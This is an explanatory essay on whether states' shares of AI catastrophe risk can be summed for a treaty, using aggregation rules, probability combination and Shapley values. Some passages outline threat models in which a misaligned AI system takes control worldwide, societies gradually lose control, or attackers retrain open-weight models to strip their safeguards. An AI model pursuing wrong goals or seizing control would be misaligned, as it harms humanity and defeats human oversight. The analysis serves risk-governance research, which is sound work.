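# Do states' contributions to AI catastrophe risk add up?

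## What it means for national risks to add up

AI catastrophe risk is the probability that the development or use of artificial intelligence causes harm on a global scale, such as mass death or the permanent loss of human control over the future. Developers in a few countries build the most capable systems, but people everywhere would suffer the harm. This has led to interest in an international treaty. In *Regulating AI Across Borders*, Ullah and Sohail (2025) argue that soft-law initiatives are not enough and propose a binding agreement with tiered obligations. One natural basis for the tiers is each state's contribution to the risk.

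Adding up national risks is appealing because it would let states share the burden in proportion to the danger each creates. A state responsible for a third of the danger would carry a third of the burden, just as a flatmate who uses a third of the electricity pays a third of the bill. The bill can be split this way because electricity use is measured in kilowatt-hours. It is harder to say whether AI risk has a comparable unit, and that question comes before any argument about fairness.

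The definitions below assume that experts could agree on the chance of catastrophe for every possible group of states developing advanced AI, although they can't. R(S) is the risk when the states in group S develop advanced AI and all others abstain, and it is zero when no state develops it. A state's "contribution" could mean at least two things. Its stand-alone risk is the risk it would create if no other state developed the technology. Its marginal contribution is the amount by which total risk would fall if it stopped and the others continued.

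Risk is additive when these two always agree. Formally, for every group S,

R(S) = the sum of the stand-alone risks of the states in S.

If three states have stand-alone risks of 1, 2 and 3 percentage points and risk is additive, the total is 6 points. When the third state stops, the total falls by 3 points, whether or not either of the others has already stopped. That state's contribution is therefore 3 points on any method of counting, and a treaty could specify that number.

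Two identical rival states might each create 1 point of risk if alone, because they would go slowly, but 10 points together, because they rush. Their stand-alone risks sum to 2, which leaves 8 points unassigned. Their marginal contributions, meaning the risk each adds when the other is already present, are 9 each and sum to 18, which is 8 more than the total. An even split looks fair here only because the states are identical. If one had started the rush or had twice the computing power, arithmetic alone would not determine a fair split. Formulas such as the Shapley value can always make the shares sum to the total, but each state's share then depends on what the other states do.

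The definition includes the words "for every group" because a total can match the sum of stand-alone risks by luck. For instance, rivalry between two states might raise the risk by exactly as much as a third state's safety research lowers it. The match would disappear if any one of the three states were removed.

### Carbon dioxide as the model case

The warming effect of carbon dioxide is close to additive. The IPCC, the United Nations panel that assesses climate science, found in 2021 that warming rises almost linearly with cumulative emissions, by about 0.45°C for every 1,000 billion tonnes (likely range 0.27 to 0.63°C). Humanity emitted roughly 2,390 billion tonnes between 1850 and 2019.

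This makes national accounts simple. *National contributions to climate change due to historical emissions of carbon dioxide* (Jones, Peters and colleagues, 2023) multiplies each country's cumulative emissions by that constant, regardless of when the emissions occurred. A country that has emitted 100 billion tonnes has, on the best estimate, warmed the planet by about 0.045°C. Because a tonne has the same effect whoever emits it, the calculation doesn't require knowing any other country's emissions.

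The constant is uncertain by more than a factor of two, but for the purpose of dividing responsibility this hardly matters. It multiplies every country's figure alike, so 100 billion tonnes out of 2,390 is about 4% of the warming from carbon dioxide whichever value turns out to be right. Scientists can disagree about how bad the problem is and still agree about the shares. (The simple rule covers only carbon dioxide and temperature; methane needs a different calculation, and damage need not rise in step with warming.)

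Under the principle of common but differentiated responsibilities, every state has a duty to protect the climate, but the duty is greater for states that are more responsible for the problem or have greater means. Article 3 of the 1992 climate treaty, in the UNFCCC's *Full Text of the Convention*, concludes that developed countries "should take the lead". The principle is easiest to apply to a harm like carbon dioxide because there are figures for states' past emissions, and these sum to the total. Negotiators can still disagree about how to use the figures, such as which year to start from or how much allowance to make for poverty.

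Campaigners have already extended the principle to AI. In the *Joint statement issued by the Global Digital Justice Forum* (2026), two civil-society networks, the Global Digital Justice Forum and the Global South Alliance, asked the United Nations' Global Dialogue on AI Governance to apply it to international cooperation. Third World Network reports that the networks start from an unequal world economy that holds back digital infrastructure in developing countries, and that they want global support for AI systems that those countries lead. Their argument rests on countries' means and past injustice rather than on shares of catastrophe risk, so it would stand even if nobody could divide the risk.

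According to the same statement, a handful of American and Chinese corporations control over 90% of the world's AI data centre capacity. A country's share of that capacity would measure its share of the danger only if each unit of computing power added the same amount of risk regardless of who runs it, how carefully, and against which rivals. The equivalent assumption holds for carbon dioxide because of physics, but whether it holds for AI is the question in dispute.

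Companies train most AI models, but there are two reasons to record the risk under states, as Jones and colleagues do with the carbon emissions from power stations and cars in each country. The first is that states have the power to regulate. The economist Scott Barrett, in the first chapter of the International Task Force on Global Public Goods' *Cross-Cutting Issues* (2006), points out that states can tax their citizens and order industries to cut pollution, while no world government can do the same to states. The second is that states have legal responsibilities. In the preamble to their climate convention, the members of the United Nations recalled that states bear responsibility for activities within their jurisdiction. *Confronting Catastrophic Risk* (2025) makes a parallel argument for AI. It argues that the possibility of an existential threat obliges states to act even without scientific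 consensus about it, and that after an attack that falls short of ending humanity, they would have to investigate and prosecute the people behind the system. AI risk is still harder to assign to a state than carbon emissions are. A smokestack stands in one country, whereas developers can train a model in one country, run it in a second and lose a copy to thieves in a third, so someone has to decide which state to record the risk under.

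### Four rules for combining contributions

Economists who study public goods have identified a few ways in which separate efforts combine into a common result. A public good, such as clean air, is one that nobody can keep others from using and that one person can enjoy without leaving less for others. Safety from a global catastrophe is a public good in this sense. *Global Public Goods* (Buchholz and Sandler, 2021) lists four properties that affect the prospects for supplying such a good. One is the aggregation rule, which determines how individual contributions combine into the amount everyone gets.

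Under a sum rule, every contribution counts in the same way, as when colleagues put money in an envelope for a leaving present. Under the weakest-link rule, the smallest contribution sets the result, as when a convoy crosses the ocean at the speed of its slowest ship. Under the best-shot rule, only the largest contribution matters. If ten people search a house for a lost key, only one of them needs to find it. Under a threshold rule, nothing happens until the combined amount passes a certain level, as when passengers overload a lift. No passenger's weight is dangerous alone, so it would be odd to blame the whole overload on the last person to step in.

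Suppose three states put 2, 5 and 9 units of effort into a safeguard. The rule for combining their efforts determines how much protection the world gets and how much one more unit adds.

| Rule | Result for everyone | If the state at 2 adds a unit | If the state at 9 adds a unit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sum | 16 | 17 | 17 |
| Weakest link | 2 | 3 | 2 |
| Best shot | 9 | 9 | 10 |
| Threshold of 17 | Failure | Success | Success |

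The sum rule is the only one under which a unit has the same value regardless of who supplies it and what the others have done. In the threshold case, a unit from anyone brings success here only because the total is 16. The same unit would achieve nothing at 12 and would be superfluous at 20.

The names of the rules can mislead, because a minimum becomes a maximum when one measures risk instead of safety. If the world is only as safe as its least careful state, then the risk to the world equals the risk from its most dangerous state. This weakest-link rule applies only to states that can build a catastrophic system, however lax the regulations are in other states.

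The economist Jack Hirshleifer wrote the standard treatment of the weakest-link and best-shot rules in 1983. Brooks retells Hirshleifer's classic example, a low-lying island called Anarchia, in *Weak Links in the Theory of Weakest-Link Public Goods*. Each resident builds a dyke along his own stretch of coast, and when the sea rises it comes in over the lowest one. Building higher than the neighbours is therefore wasted effort, but shirking doesn't help either, because the shirker floods along with everyone else.

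A two-person version, which Brooks takes from a later textbook, shows how this changes the incentives. Building costs each resident 1, and each gains 2 if both build, so building together leaves each 1 ahead. A resident who builds alone ends up 1 behind, and if neither builds, both stay at zero. Each therefore does best by matching the other, and the obstacle to safety is doubt about whether the neighbour will build. Under a sum rule, by contrast, a resident can often do better by leaving the work to others. Hirshleifer concluded that voluntary effort falls short of the ideal by less under the weakest-link rule than under a sum rule, and by more under the best-shot rule.

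Brooks objects that a resident of the island could wall in his whole plot. On a square island split evenly between two people, he would build along three side-lengths instead of two, so his neighbour's negligence would cost him money but would not endanger his land. This is wasteful, because if the neighbour later builds along his own coast, the two will have built five side-lengths of wall, where a joint sea wall needs four. The weakest-link rule thus holds only where private protection is impossible or ruinously expensive. A state might likewise protect itself against some AI dangers, say by hardening its networks against automated cyberattacks, and to that extent its safety does not depend on the laxest state. It is hard to see how a state could protect itself in this way against a system able to take control worldwide.

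Barrett's *Why Cooperate?* (2007) applies the types to world politics, with separate chapters on single best efforts, weakest links and aggregate efforts. Anomaly's *Book Review* (2009) goes through the main examples. One capable country could save everyone from an asteroid by building a missile system to deflect it. Polio disappears only if every country gets rid of it. Climate change falls between these cases. The world can slow it without Monaco or Montenegro, whose emissions are too small to matter much, but no country can slow it alone.

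What a treaty can do depends on how states' contributions combine. In the earlier chapter for the International Task Force on Global Public Goods, Barrett argued that a treaty can help where contributions sum, but may be the wrong instrument for a weakest-link good, because states join treaties voluntarily and a weakest-link good needs all of them. A good that one country can supply alone may not need a treaty. If the country that benefits most gains more than the whole cost, it will probably pay by itself, as the United States did for polio vaccines. If no single country's gain covers the cost but their combined gains do, they have to coordinate, as European states did to build the particle physics laboratory CERN.

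AI dangers may not all combine across states by the same rule. The team behind the AI Safety Fundamentals courses describes two routes by which humanity might permanently lose power. In one, a single organisation deploys a highly capable system that pursues the wrong goals. That is a weakest-link problem among the states able to host such an organisation, and a state's average conduct or share of the world's computing power is a poor guide to the risk. In the other, many businesses, though a small share of the total, deploy somewhat capable systems that also pursue the wrong goals. That seems more like a threshold problem, or perhaps a sum over some range. Finding a safety method that works and that every developer could copy would be a best-shot problem.

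The same team also describes a race to the bottom, in which a developer cuts corners because it expects a rival to deploy something worse. None of the four rules captures this by itself, because each combines contributions that it takes as given, while in a race one state's contribution depends partly on another's. Before anyone can assign shares, we need evidence about which rule fits which AI danger and how far states change one another's contributions before any rule applies.

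## How separate national risks combine into one probability

Imagine that three states, A, B and C, are developing advanced AI. Each has some chance of reaching dangerous capability (the ability to build a system that could cause a global catastrophe) and some chance of then failing to keep that system safe. Multiplying these two probabilities gives the state's stand-alone risk. The figures are imaginary.

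| State | Chance of dangerous capability | Chance of then failing to keep it safe | Stand-alone risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 50% | 10% | 5% |
| B | 25% | 40% | 10% |
| C | 2% | 50% | 1% |

State B poses the largest risk, although A is the most capable and C is the most reckless. B is half as likely as A to build a dangerous system, but four times as likely to mishandle one.

The three risks sum to 16%. That is the chance of a catastrophe only if no two of the accidents could happen together. Otherwise the sum is too high, because it counts futures with two or more accidents more than once.

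### Combining the three risks

Suppose first that the accidents are independent, so that an accident in one state would tell us nothing about the odds in the others. The world escapes only if all three states avoid an accident, and the chance of that is 0.95 × 0.90 × 0.99, or 84.6%. The risk is the remaining 15.4%. For any number of independent risks p₁ to pₙ, the formula is

R = 1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂) … (1 − pₙ).

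The result is only 0.6 percentage points below the sum, because two rare accidents seldom coincide. A and B, for example, both fail in 0.5% of futures. Small independent risks are therefore almost additive, and adding them in a treaty would introduce little error.

Each state's risk can be expressed as minus the natural logarithm of the probability that the state does not cause a catastrophe. Risks in this unit add exactly, whatever their size, but only if the accidents are independent. The values are 0.051 for A, 0.105 for B and 0.010 for C. They sum to about 0.17, which converts back to a 15.4% combined probability of catastrophe.

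They might instead have a common cause. In the extreme case, every future in which A's or C's system would cause a catastrophe is also one in which B's would. The total is then just B's risk, 10%, as under the weakest-link rule. A and C could both stop without changing it. As long as the individual risks stay at 5%, 10% and 1%, no pattern of overlap can take the total below 10% or above 16%. (Rivalry could take it higher by raising the individual risks themselves.)

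A flaw in every state's safety methods does no harm in a state that never builds the dangerous system, so a shared flaw would not by itself bring the total down to 10%. Suppose any flaw that defeats A's safety work also defeats B's, and any that defeats B's also defeats C's, but the states succeed or fail independently at building dangerous systems. The total is then 14.5%, not far below the figure for fully independent accidents.

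The order in which states succeed could also matter. The first dangerous system might either cause the catastrophe or, if its makers keep it safe, prevent anyone else from building an unsafe one. Suppose A is always first if it succeeds, and B always comes before C. A contributes its full 5%. B can cause the catastrophe only if A never succeeds, which happens half the time, so B contributes 5% instead of 10%. C contributes about 0.4%, which brings the total to 10.4%. If A dropped out, the risk would rise slightly, to about 10.8%, because B's less careful system would come first more often.

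The world might be able to contain one failure but not two. If the failures are independent, the chance of at least two is only 0.64%. If they coincide as far as possible, it is 5%, nearly eight times as high. Shared flaws make failures more likely to coincide, so they reduce the risk when one failure is enough for catastrophe but raise it when a catastrophe takes several.

This table shows how far the total would fall, in percentage points, if one state stopped and the others carried on unchanged.

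| Assumption | Total risk | If A stops | If B stops | If C stops |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain sum | 16.0% | 5.0 | 10.0 | 1.0 |
| Independent accidents | 15.4% | 4.5 | 9.4 | 0.9 |
| Accidents coincide | 10.0% | 0 | 5.0 | 0 |
| First system settles the outcome | 10.4% | −0.4 | 4.9 | 0.4 |
| Two independent failures needed | 0.6% | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.1 |

The three falls sum to the total only in the top row. They sum to half the total when accidents coincide, and to about twice the total when a catastrophe needs two failures.

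### How alike AI systems fail

There is no record of AI catastrophes from which to measure how often they would coincide, but researchers have measured whether AI models make the same ordinary mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared models' answers on two public leaderboards of multiple-choice questions. On one, when two models both answered wrongly, they chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, compared with the one third expected by chance. On the other, which covers 349 models, they did so 42% of the time, compared with 13% expected by chance. Models from the same company shared more errors, but so did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies. If that pattern extends to safety, the leading states' systems may fail in more similar ways than those of less advanced states.

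AI models from different companies also tend to make similar errors when forecasting. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind on 568 questions whose answers had since become known. The correlations between their errors ranged from 0.74 to 0.82, where 1 would be a perfect correlation. Overlapping training data is one likely reason.

These figures need some care because random choice is a weak baseline for independence. Two pupils who have never met will often give the same wrong answer to an exam question because it is the tempting one. *The Subjectivity of Monoculture* (2026) makes the general point that how alike models seem can change drastically with the definition of independence and with the choice of models and questions. A wrong answer in a quiz is also very different from a loss of control.

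The methods that developers use give a more direct reason to expect common safety failures. *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (Dung and Mai, 2025) compares seven techniques for making AI systems safe with seven conditions under which such techniques might fail. It tentatively concludes that many of these conditions would affect several techniques at once. For example, a sudden jump in capability might defeat methods that worked on weaker systems. The paper considers layers of protection around a single system. Ten layers that each fail 10% of the time all fail together once in ten billion times if they are independent, but 10% of the time if they are perfectly correlated. A state that uses different techniques from its rivals could likewise fail for the same reasons they do.

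Shared components can also link states' safety failures, because a flaw in a widely used open model passes to everything built on it, including systems in other countries. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026), which looks at AI from an insurer's point of view, lists dangers that cut across companies, such as poisoned training data that reaches every developer and flaws in the protocols that connect AI agents to other software. It also gives some reason for optimism, because companies maintain several families of models with different weaknesses. Assuming that states' safety failures are fully independent looks too hopeful, but nothing in this evidence shows that they would coincide completely.

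### When the risks are large

Adding large risks gives the wrong combined probability even when the risks are independent. Suppose each of three developers has an 80% chance of building a system able to kill everyone, and only a 10% chance of making that system safe. Each developer's stand-alone risk is 0.80 × 0.90, or 72%. The three risks sum to 216%, which cannot be a probability.

We can calculate the total risk correctly by again assuming that the first developer to succeed settles the outcome. With two developers, the chance that at least one succeeds is 96%, and the chance that the first successful system is unsafe is 90%, so the risk is 0.96 × 0.90 = 86.4%. A third developer raises the chance of success to 99.2% and the risk to 89.28%, an increase of 2.88 percentage points, although that developer alone would create a 72% risk.

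Under this assumption, only the first system can cause a catastrophe. If it is safe, it protects everyone from later systems, and if it is unsafe, nobody is left for them to harm. Extra developers make it more likely that someone builds a first system, but they don't change the chance that it is unsafe. Without the assumption, each developer would add a separate chance of disaster. The risk would then be 92.2% with two developers and 97.8% with three. The third would add 5.6 percentage points, about twice what it adds under the assumption but still far less than the 72% risk from one developer alone.

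This is overdetermination, in which several developers are each enough to bring about the catastrophe, so removing any one of them changes the risk little. But if all three stopped, the risk would fall by 89.28 points, 31 times the fall from one stopping alone. Most of that benefit appears only when the last developer stops. A treaty that credited each state with its marginal contribution would credit the three with 8.64 points between them and leave more than 80 unassigned.

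Expected losses can be added even when probabilities can't. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) point out in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* that this holds whether or not the events causing the losses are independent. In the earlier example, if an accident in state A, B or C would kill a million people, the expected deaths are 50,000 from A, 100,000 from B and 10,000 from C. The total is 160,000, even if the accidents tend to coincide. So national risks can add up for disasters that are limited and repeatable, provided that one accident doesn't make another more likely or more deadly. Losses from extinction don't add in this way, because extinction can happen only once and a second fatal accident would add nothing to the loss.

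### Which dangers follow which rule

For separate accidents, the formula for independent risks is a good starting point. In *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks*, Hendrycks, Mazeika and Woodside (2023) compare possible accidents at AI developers to Chernobyl and the Challenger disaster, and emphasise causes such as a weak safety culture or the suppression of internal concerns. These failings are mostly local, and an unsafe laboratory in one country needn't make laboratories elsewhere less safe. If each risk is small, adding the national risks therefore gives a fairly reliable estimate of the combined probability of such accidents. The estimate is much less reliable for accidents caused by a flaw in the technology itself.

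Public release of a dangerous model is the clearest case in which one state's failure is enough to put everyone at risk. A developer cannot withdraw a model once it has published the weights, the numbers that determine how the model behaves (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026, *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*). Anyone who has the weights can try to remove the safeguards, and a single altered copy can reach many users. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, retraining a model on harmful examples can disable its safeguards, and it is uncertain how well newer protections would withstand real attackers. Once one state allows a release, other states cannot protect anyone from that model by keeping their own secret, and a second release of a similar model adds little risk.

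Open release is irreversible, but whether it would lead to catastrophe is less clear. Tse and colleagues note that running and modifying the largest models takes considerable computing power and expertise, which limits the danger mainly to well-resourced groups. They also leave loss of control out of their list of risks because they see no substantial evidence that open release makes it worse. The "one is enough" rule therefore applies mainly to misuse.

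The risk of takeover by the first very capable system would depend on whoever is in the lead. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) model this with two competing firms, and they think the model might also apply to the United States and China. In the model, the risk at any moment depends on how far the leader's capability exceeds a safety threshold, which rises steadily as safety research progresses. If the leader's capability is 8 and the threshold is 6, the gap is 2. A follower that moves from 3 to 7 leaves the gap at 2 and adds no risk. It would add risk only after passing 8.

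This is an assumption of Fudenberg and Koh's model, not a finding about AI. It fits if only the most advanced systems can take over and every developer can use the same safety methods equally well. Blomquist, Siegel and colleagues (2025) instead apply the weakest-link rule to AI in *Examining AI Safety as a Global Public Good*. They argue that unsafe development in any location could endanger everyone, so every place that develops or deploys AI needs basic safeguards. If a system well behind the frontier is already dangerous, they are right and the leader rule fails. The case for applying the leader rule to takeover therefore depends on a guess about how much capability a takeover requires.

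It is less clear how national risks combine when the danger is gradual. *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (2024) contrasts a single decisive event with a build-up of smaller harms that eventually passes a critical threshold. For example, societies might hand over so many decisions to AI systems that they could no longer take them back. No single state's deployment need be enough to cause this, and the change needn't be abrupt. Sienicki and Sienicki illustrate it with an S-shaped curve from 0 to 1, on which the same step that raises a score from 0.02 to 0.05 near the bottom raises it from 0.50 to 0.73 in the middle. A state's contribution would thus depend heavily on how much the others had already deployed. A threshold rule is a plausible but loose match for this kind of danger, since nobody has located the threshold, and Sienicki and Sienicki don't fit their curve to data.

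Harms that grow with the number of users come closest to adding up the way carbon dioxide emissions do. Hendrycks and colleagues argue that the chance of an engineered pandemic is proportional to the number of people with the skills and technology to make a pathogen. They cite an estimate of 30,000 such people and warn that AI assistants could multiply that number many times over. If each person had a one-in-ten-million chance of starting a pandemic each year, 30,000 people would create an annual risk of 0.3%, and ten times as many would create a risk of 3%. A state whose AI systems gave these skills to another 10,000 people would add about 0.1 percentage points, almost regardless of what other states did.

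But proportionality holds only if all these people are equally dangerous and the total is small. A thousand times as many people would create a risk of 95%, not 300%. In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom imagines an extreme case, a world in which anyone could make a nuclear bomb from glass, metal and a battery. So many people could do it that somebody almost certainly would, and keeping the method from 10,000 of them would hardly change the odds.

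## Ways of dividing a shared risk among states

States A, B and C from the earlier example have stand-alone risks of 5%, 10% and 1%, which add up to 16%. But the total risk is 15.36% if their accidents are independent and 10% if the accidents coincide as far as possible. A treaty that charges each state for its share of the risk therefore needs a rule for dividing the total.

A method for dividing a shared risk could assign each state its stand-alone risk, its marginal contribution, or an average contribution, found by dividing the total equally or in proportion to some measure of activity. It could also use the Shapley value, which the mathematician Lloyd Shapley introduced in the early 1950s. This is a state's marginal contribution averaged over every order in which the states could have joined. The table shows the results in rounded percentage points.

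| Case | Measure | A | B | C | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent accidents (total 15.36) | Stand-alone risk | 5 | 10 | 1 | 16 |
| | Marginal contribution | 4.46 | 9.41 | 0.86 | 14.72 |
| | Equal average | 5.12 | 5.12 | 5.12 | 15.36 |
| | Shapley value | 4.73 | 9.70 | 0.93 | 15.36 |
| Accidents coincide (total 10) | Stand-alone risk | 5 | 10 | 1 | 16 |
| | Marginal contribution | 0 | 5 | 0 | 5 |
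| | Equal average | 3.33 | 3.33 | 3.33 | 10 |
| | Shapley value | 2.33 | 7.33 | 0.33 | 10 |

If the accidents are independent, B is responsible for between 62% and 64% of the sum on every measure except the equal average. If the accidents coincide, the measures give very different results.

An equal split assigns C as much risk as B, although C alone would create a tenth of B's risk. Splitting by computing power can mislead too. Suppose A does 60% of the three states' AI computing, B 30% and C 10%. A's share of the 15.36 points is then 9.2 and B's is 4.6, although B alone would be twice as dangerous as A. An average is attractive because it can be based on computer chips, which inspectors can count, unlike risk.

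### An average over orders of joining

The Shapley value calculation treats the states as if they began developing AI one at a time, and assigns each state the risk it adds when it starts. That amount depends on which states have already started. If the accidents coincide, A adds 5 points when it starts first and nothing when it starts after B. Three states can start in six different orders.

| Order of joining | A adds | B adds | C adds |
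|---|---|---|---|
| A, B, C | 5 | 5 | 0 |
| A, C, B | 5 | 5 | 0 |
| B, A, C | 0 | 10 | 0 |
| B, C, A | 0 | 10 | 0 |
| C, A, B | 4 | 5 | 1 |
| C, B, A | 0 | 9 | 1 |
| Average | 2.33 | 7.33 | 0.33 |

Each row sums to 10, so the averages do too. The orders are hypothetical, so it doesn't matter which state actually started first. Shapley (1967), in *The "Value of the Game" as a Tool in Theoretical Economics*, described the value as a player's expected marginal worth to a coalition that forms at random.

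With n states, the Shapley value of state i is

φᵢ = the sum, over every group S that includes i, of [(|S| − 1)! (n − |S|)! / n!] × [R(S) − R(S without i)].

Here |S| is the number of states in the group, and 3! means 3 × 2 × 1. The first bracket is the fraction of orders in which exactly the other states in the group arrive before i. The second is the risk that i adds when it joins them. When A joins B and C, the first bracket is (2! × 0!)/3!, or one third. This matches the table, where A comes last in two of the six orders.

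The case for this formula is that no other rule satisfies four conditions, or axioms, that many people find fair.

- Efficiency: the shares sum to the total, so no risk goes unassigned.
- Symmetry: two states that would add the same amount to every group of other states have equal shares.
- Null player: a state that would add nothing to any group has a share of zero.
- Additivity across games: if negotiators divide the expected deaths from accidents and then the expected deaths from misuse, each state's two shares sum to its share of the combined deaths.

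(Encyclopedia of Mathematics' *Shapley value* has Shapley's original list of three, which rolls efficiency and the null player condition into one.)

Marginal contributions fail the first test. Jackson, Leyton-Brown and Shoham, in *The Shapley Value*, give the example of a project that is worth 1 if everyone takes part and nothing otherwise. Every member's marginal contribution is then 1, so the contributions add up to the number of members instead of 1. An equal average fails the null player test, because it would assign a state with no AI industry the same share as the United States.

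Expected deaths from two catastrophes can be added, but if both catastrophes could happen, their probabilities sum to more than the probability of at least one happening. Mu and Najib (2026) prove a version of this for shares of responsibility in *Counterfactual Reasoning for Causal Responsibility Attribution in Probabilistic Multi-Agent Systems*. An agent's share for the occurrence of either outcome is at most the sum of its shares for each, and they prove equality only for outcomes that cannot occur together and that the agents had some chance of avoiding.

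### The airport runway

A simple example from the economics of airports explains the Shapley values for coinciding accidents. A runway long enough for the largest plane also serves every smaller one, so a runway for a group of planes costs only as much as the one its largest plane needs. Suppose a small plane needs a runway costing $1 million, a medium one $5 million and a large one $10 million. All three planes use the part of the runway that the first $1 million buys, so each pays a third of that amount. The medium and large planes split the next $4 million, and the large plane alone pays the last $5 million. In total, the small plane pays $0.33 million, the medium plane $2.33 million and the large plane $7.33 million.

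Littlechild and Owen (1973) showed in *A Simple Expression for the Shapley Value in a Special Case* that a rule of this kind, which others had already proposed for landing charges, produces exactly the Shapley value. Risk has the same structure when accidents coincide. Any one of the three states would create the first point of risk, either A or B would create the next four, and only B would create the last five.

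The comparison also shows why C's share is odd. The owner of the small plane gets a runway for the money, whereas C is assigned a third of a point for a danger that would be just as large if C had never built anything.

### A threshold in computing power

Suppose a catastrophe is certain once the total computing power devoted to advanced AI reaches some level, and impossible below it. State X has 50 units, Y has 30 and Z has 20.

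| Danger needs | Measure | X | Y | Z |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60 units | Stand-alone risk | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| | Marginal contribution | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| | Shapley value | 2/3 | 1/6 | 1/6 |
| 45 units | Stand-alone risk | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| | Marginal contribution | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| | Shapley value | 2/3 | 1/6 | 1/6 |

If the danger requires 60 units, no state can create it alone. Only X's withdrawal would end it, because Y and Z have just 50 units between them. If the danger requires 45 units, X is enough alone, and so are Y and Z together. Any one state could then withdraw without ending the danger, so each state's marginal contribution is zero even though the catastrophe is certain.

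The Shapley shares come from adding the states one at a time, in each of the six possible orders, and counting how often each state pushes the total over the threshold. X does this in every order except the two where it is added first, if the threshold is 60, or the two where it is added last, if the threshold is 45. At either threshold, X is therefore decisive in four orders, and Y and Z in one each.

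Shapley's 1967 paper contains the same numbers in an example about gloves. One person owns a left-hand glove, two people own a right-hand glove each, and a pair sells for a dollar. The Shapley value gives the left-hand glove's owner about 67 cents and each of the others about 17. In a competitive market the right-hand gloves would sell for nothing, because either owner could be replaced by the other. Shapley thought the right-hand gloves' owners deserved some credit for their bargaining power, since they could agree to withhold one glove.

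Y's share equals Z's, although Y has 30 units of computing power and Z has 20, because Y's extra ten units never make a difference. A treaty that split the bill by computing power would instead charge the three states 50%, 30% and 20%. A threshold stops contributions from adding up only to the extent that people have some idea where it is. If experts thought it was equally likely to lie anywhere between 0 and 100 units, a group with 50 units would have a 50% chance of reaching it, and one with 80 units an 80% chance. The expected risk would then be exactly additive, and every measure in the table would give 50, 30 and 20 points, so splitting the bill by computing power would be correct.

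### What the shares depend on

A Shapley calculation needs the risk for every possible group of states. Three states form seven groups, ten form 1,023 and thirty form more than a billion. A reader commenting on *an interactive shapley value explainer* raises this problem for real uses of the method in general, since valuing even one group seems to take a lot of work. The problem is worse for AI, because only one group of states is developing it at any time, and nobody can observe the risk even for that group.

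Negotiators could avoid this by assuming an aggregation rule, and would then need only one number for each state. But the shares would depend on which rule they assumed. A's Shapley value is 4.73 points if accidents are independent and 2.33 if they coincide. The formula can divide the total under either rule, so it can't be used to determine which rule is true.

Dividing the risk also requires an assumption about what states outside the group do. So far we have assumed that they don't develop advanced AI. Mu and Najib instead assume that anyone outside the group does their best to avoid the harm. In their example, two self-driving cars approach an icy junction at right angles and neither brakes, so they crash. If both had braked, one would have failed to stop 20% of the time and the other 60%, so they would still have crashed 12% of the time. Mu and Najib therefore divide only the avoidable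 88 percentage points, giving 64 to the car that was better able to stop and 24 to the other.

This choice could matter a great deal in a treaty. In the earlier example, A had a 10% chance of failing to keep a dangerous system safe, B a 40% chance and C a 50% chance. Negotiators might accept 10% as the lowest achievable chance of failure and hold states responsible only for the excess. If accidents are independent, A's share would then fall from 4.73 points to zero, B's would be about 7.1 and C's about 0.7, and the remaining 7.6 would be assigned to no state. A, the most capable state, would presumably argue for this baseline. B would reply that A has the most advanced programme but is held responsible for none of the risk.

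The shares also depend on who counts as one player. If Y and Z form a bloc in the threshold example, there are two players with 50 units each. Y and Z together then owe half the bill instead of a third, even though no chips have moved. If X instead splits into two players with 25 units each, its combined share falls from two thirds to one half. Negotiators would face this problem with the European Union, which could count as one player or as 27. In a model of small landowners, Shapley found that splitting players changes their values little if each is already small compared with the whole. That condition doesn't hold here, because a few large states do most of the advanced AI development.

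Assuming symmetry settles a moral question about how states should share the risk that their rivalry adds. Suppose one state has a stand-alone risk of 1 point and another has 3, but rivalry brings the total to 12. The Shapley value splits the 8 added points equally, for shares of 5 and 7. One could instead split them in proportion to the stand-alone risks, for shares of 3 and 9, or assign all 8 to whichever state started the race. Shapley considered unequal weights in his 1953 doctoral thesis. Owen (1968), in *A Note on the Shapley Value*, suggested reading those weights as measures of how slowly each player reaches a decision. A treaty could also base them on wealth or past conduct, but there is no mathematical reason to prefer one basis to another.

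None of these objections rules out dividing the risk. People split restaurant bills without a theory of who caused each cost, and negotiators could likewise agree on a list of players, a baseline and an aggregation rule. But they would have to bargain over all three, and a state that disliked its share would know which assumption to dispute.

### Causal share and blame

Philosophers have argued about similar cases for decades. In one of Derek Parfit's examples, two people shoot a man at the same moment, and either shot alone would have killed him. Each shooter's marginal contribution to the death is zero, even though together they killed him. *Five mistakes in moral mathematics* (Parfit, 1984) concluded that an act can be wrong because it belongs to a set of acts that together cause harm. *The Second Mistake in Moral Mathematics* (Petersson, 2004) restates the mistake as thinking that "the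 only relevant effects are the effects of this particular act".

This explains how two states could both do wrong when neither makes a difference, but it doesn't determine how much each is responsible for. In *Parfit and Moral Mathematics*, Shrader-Frechette (1987) objected that Parfit assumed there was an easy way to get from the total effects of a set of acts to responsibility for each one. The Shapley value does assign a number to each shooter, which is one half.

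The computer scientists Hana Chockler and Joseph Halpern proposed another number, the degree of responsibility, which measures how close an agent came to being decisive. It is based on the smallest change elsewhere that would make the outcome depend on that agent (summarised in Baier, Funke and colleagues, 2021, *From Verification to Causality-based Explications*). If no other change is necessary, the degree is 1. If one other agent would have to act differently first, it is 1/2, and if two would, it is 1/3. With a threshold of 60 units, X has a degree of 1, while Y and Z have 1/2 each. With a threshold of 45, all three have 1/2. The degrees sum to 2 in the first case and 1.5 in the second, so they can't serve as shares of a total.

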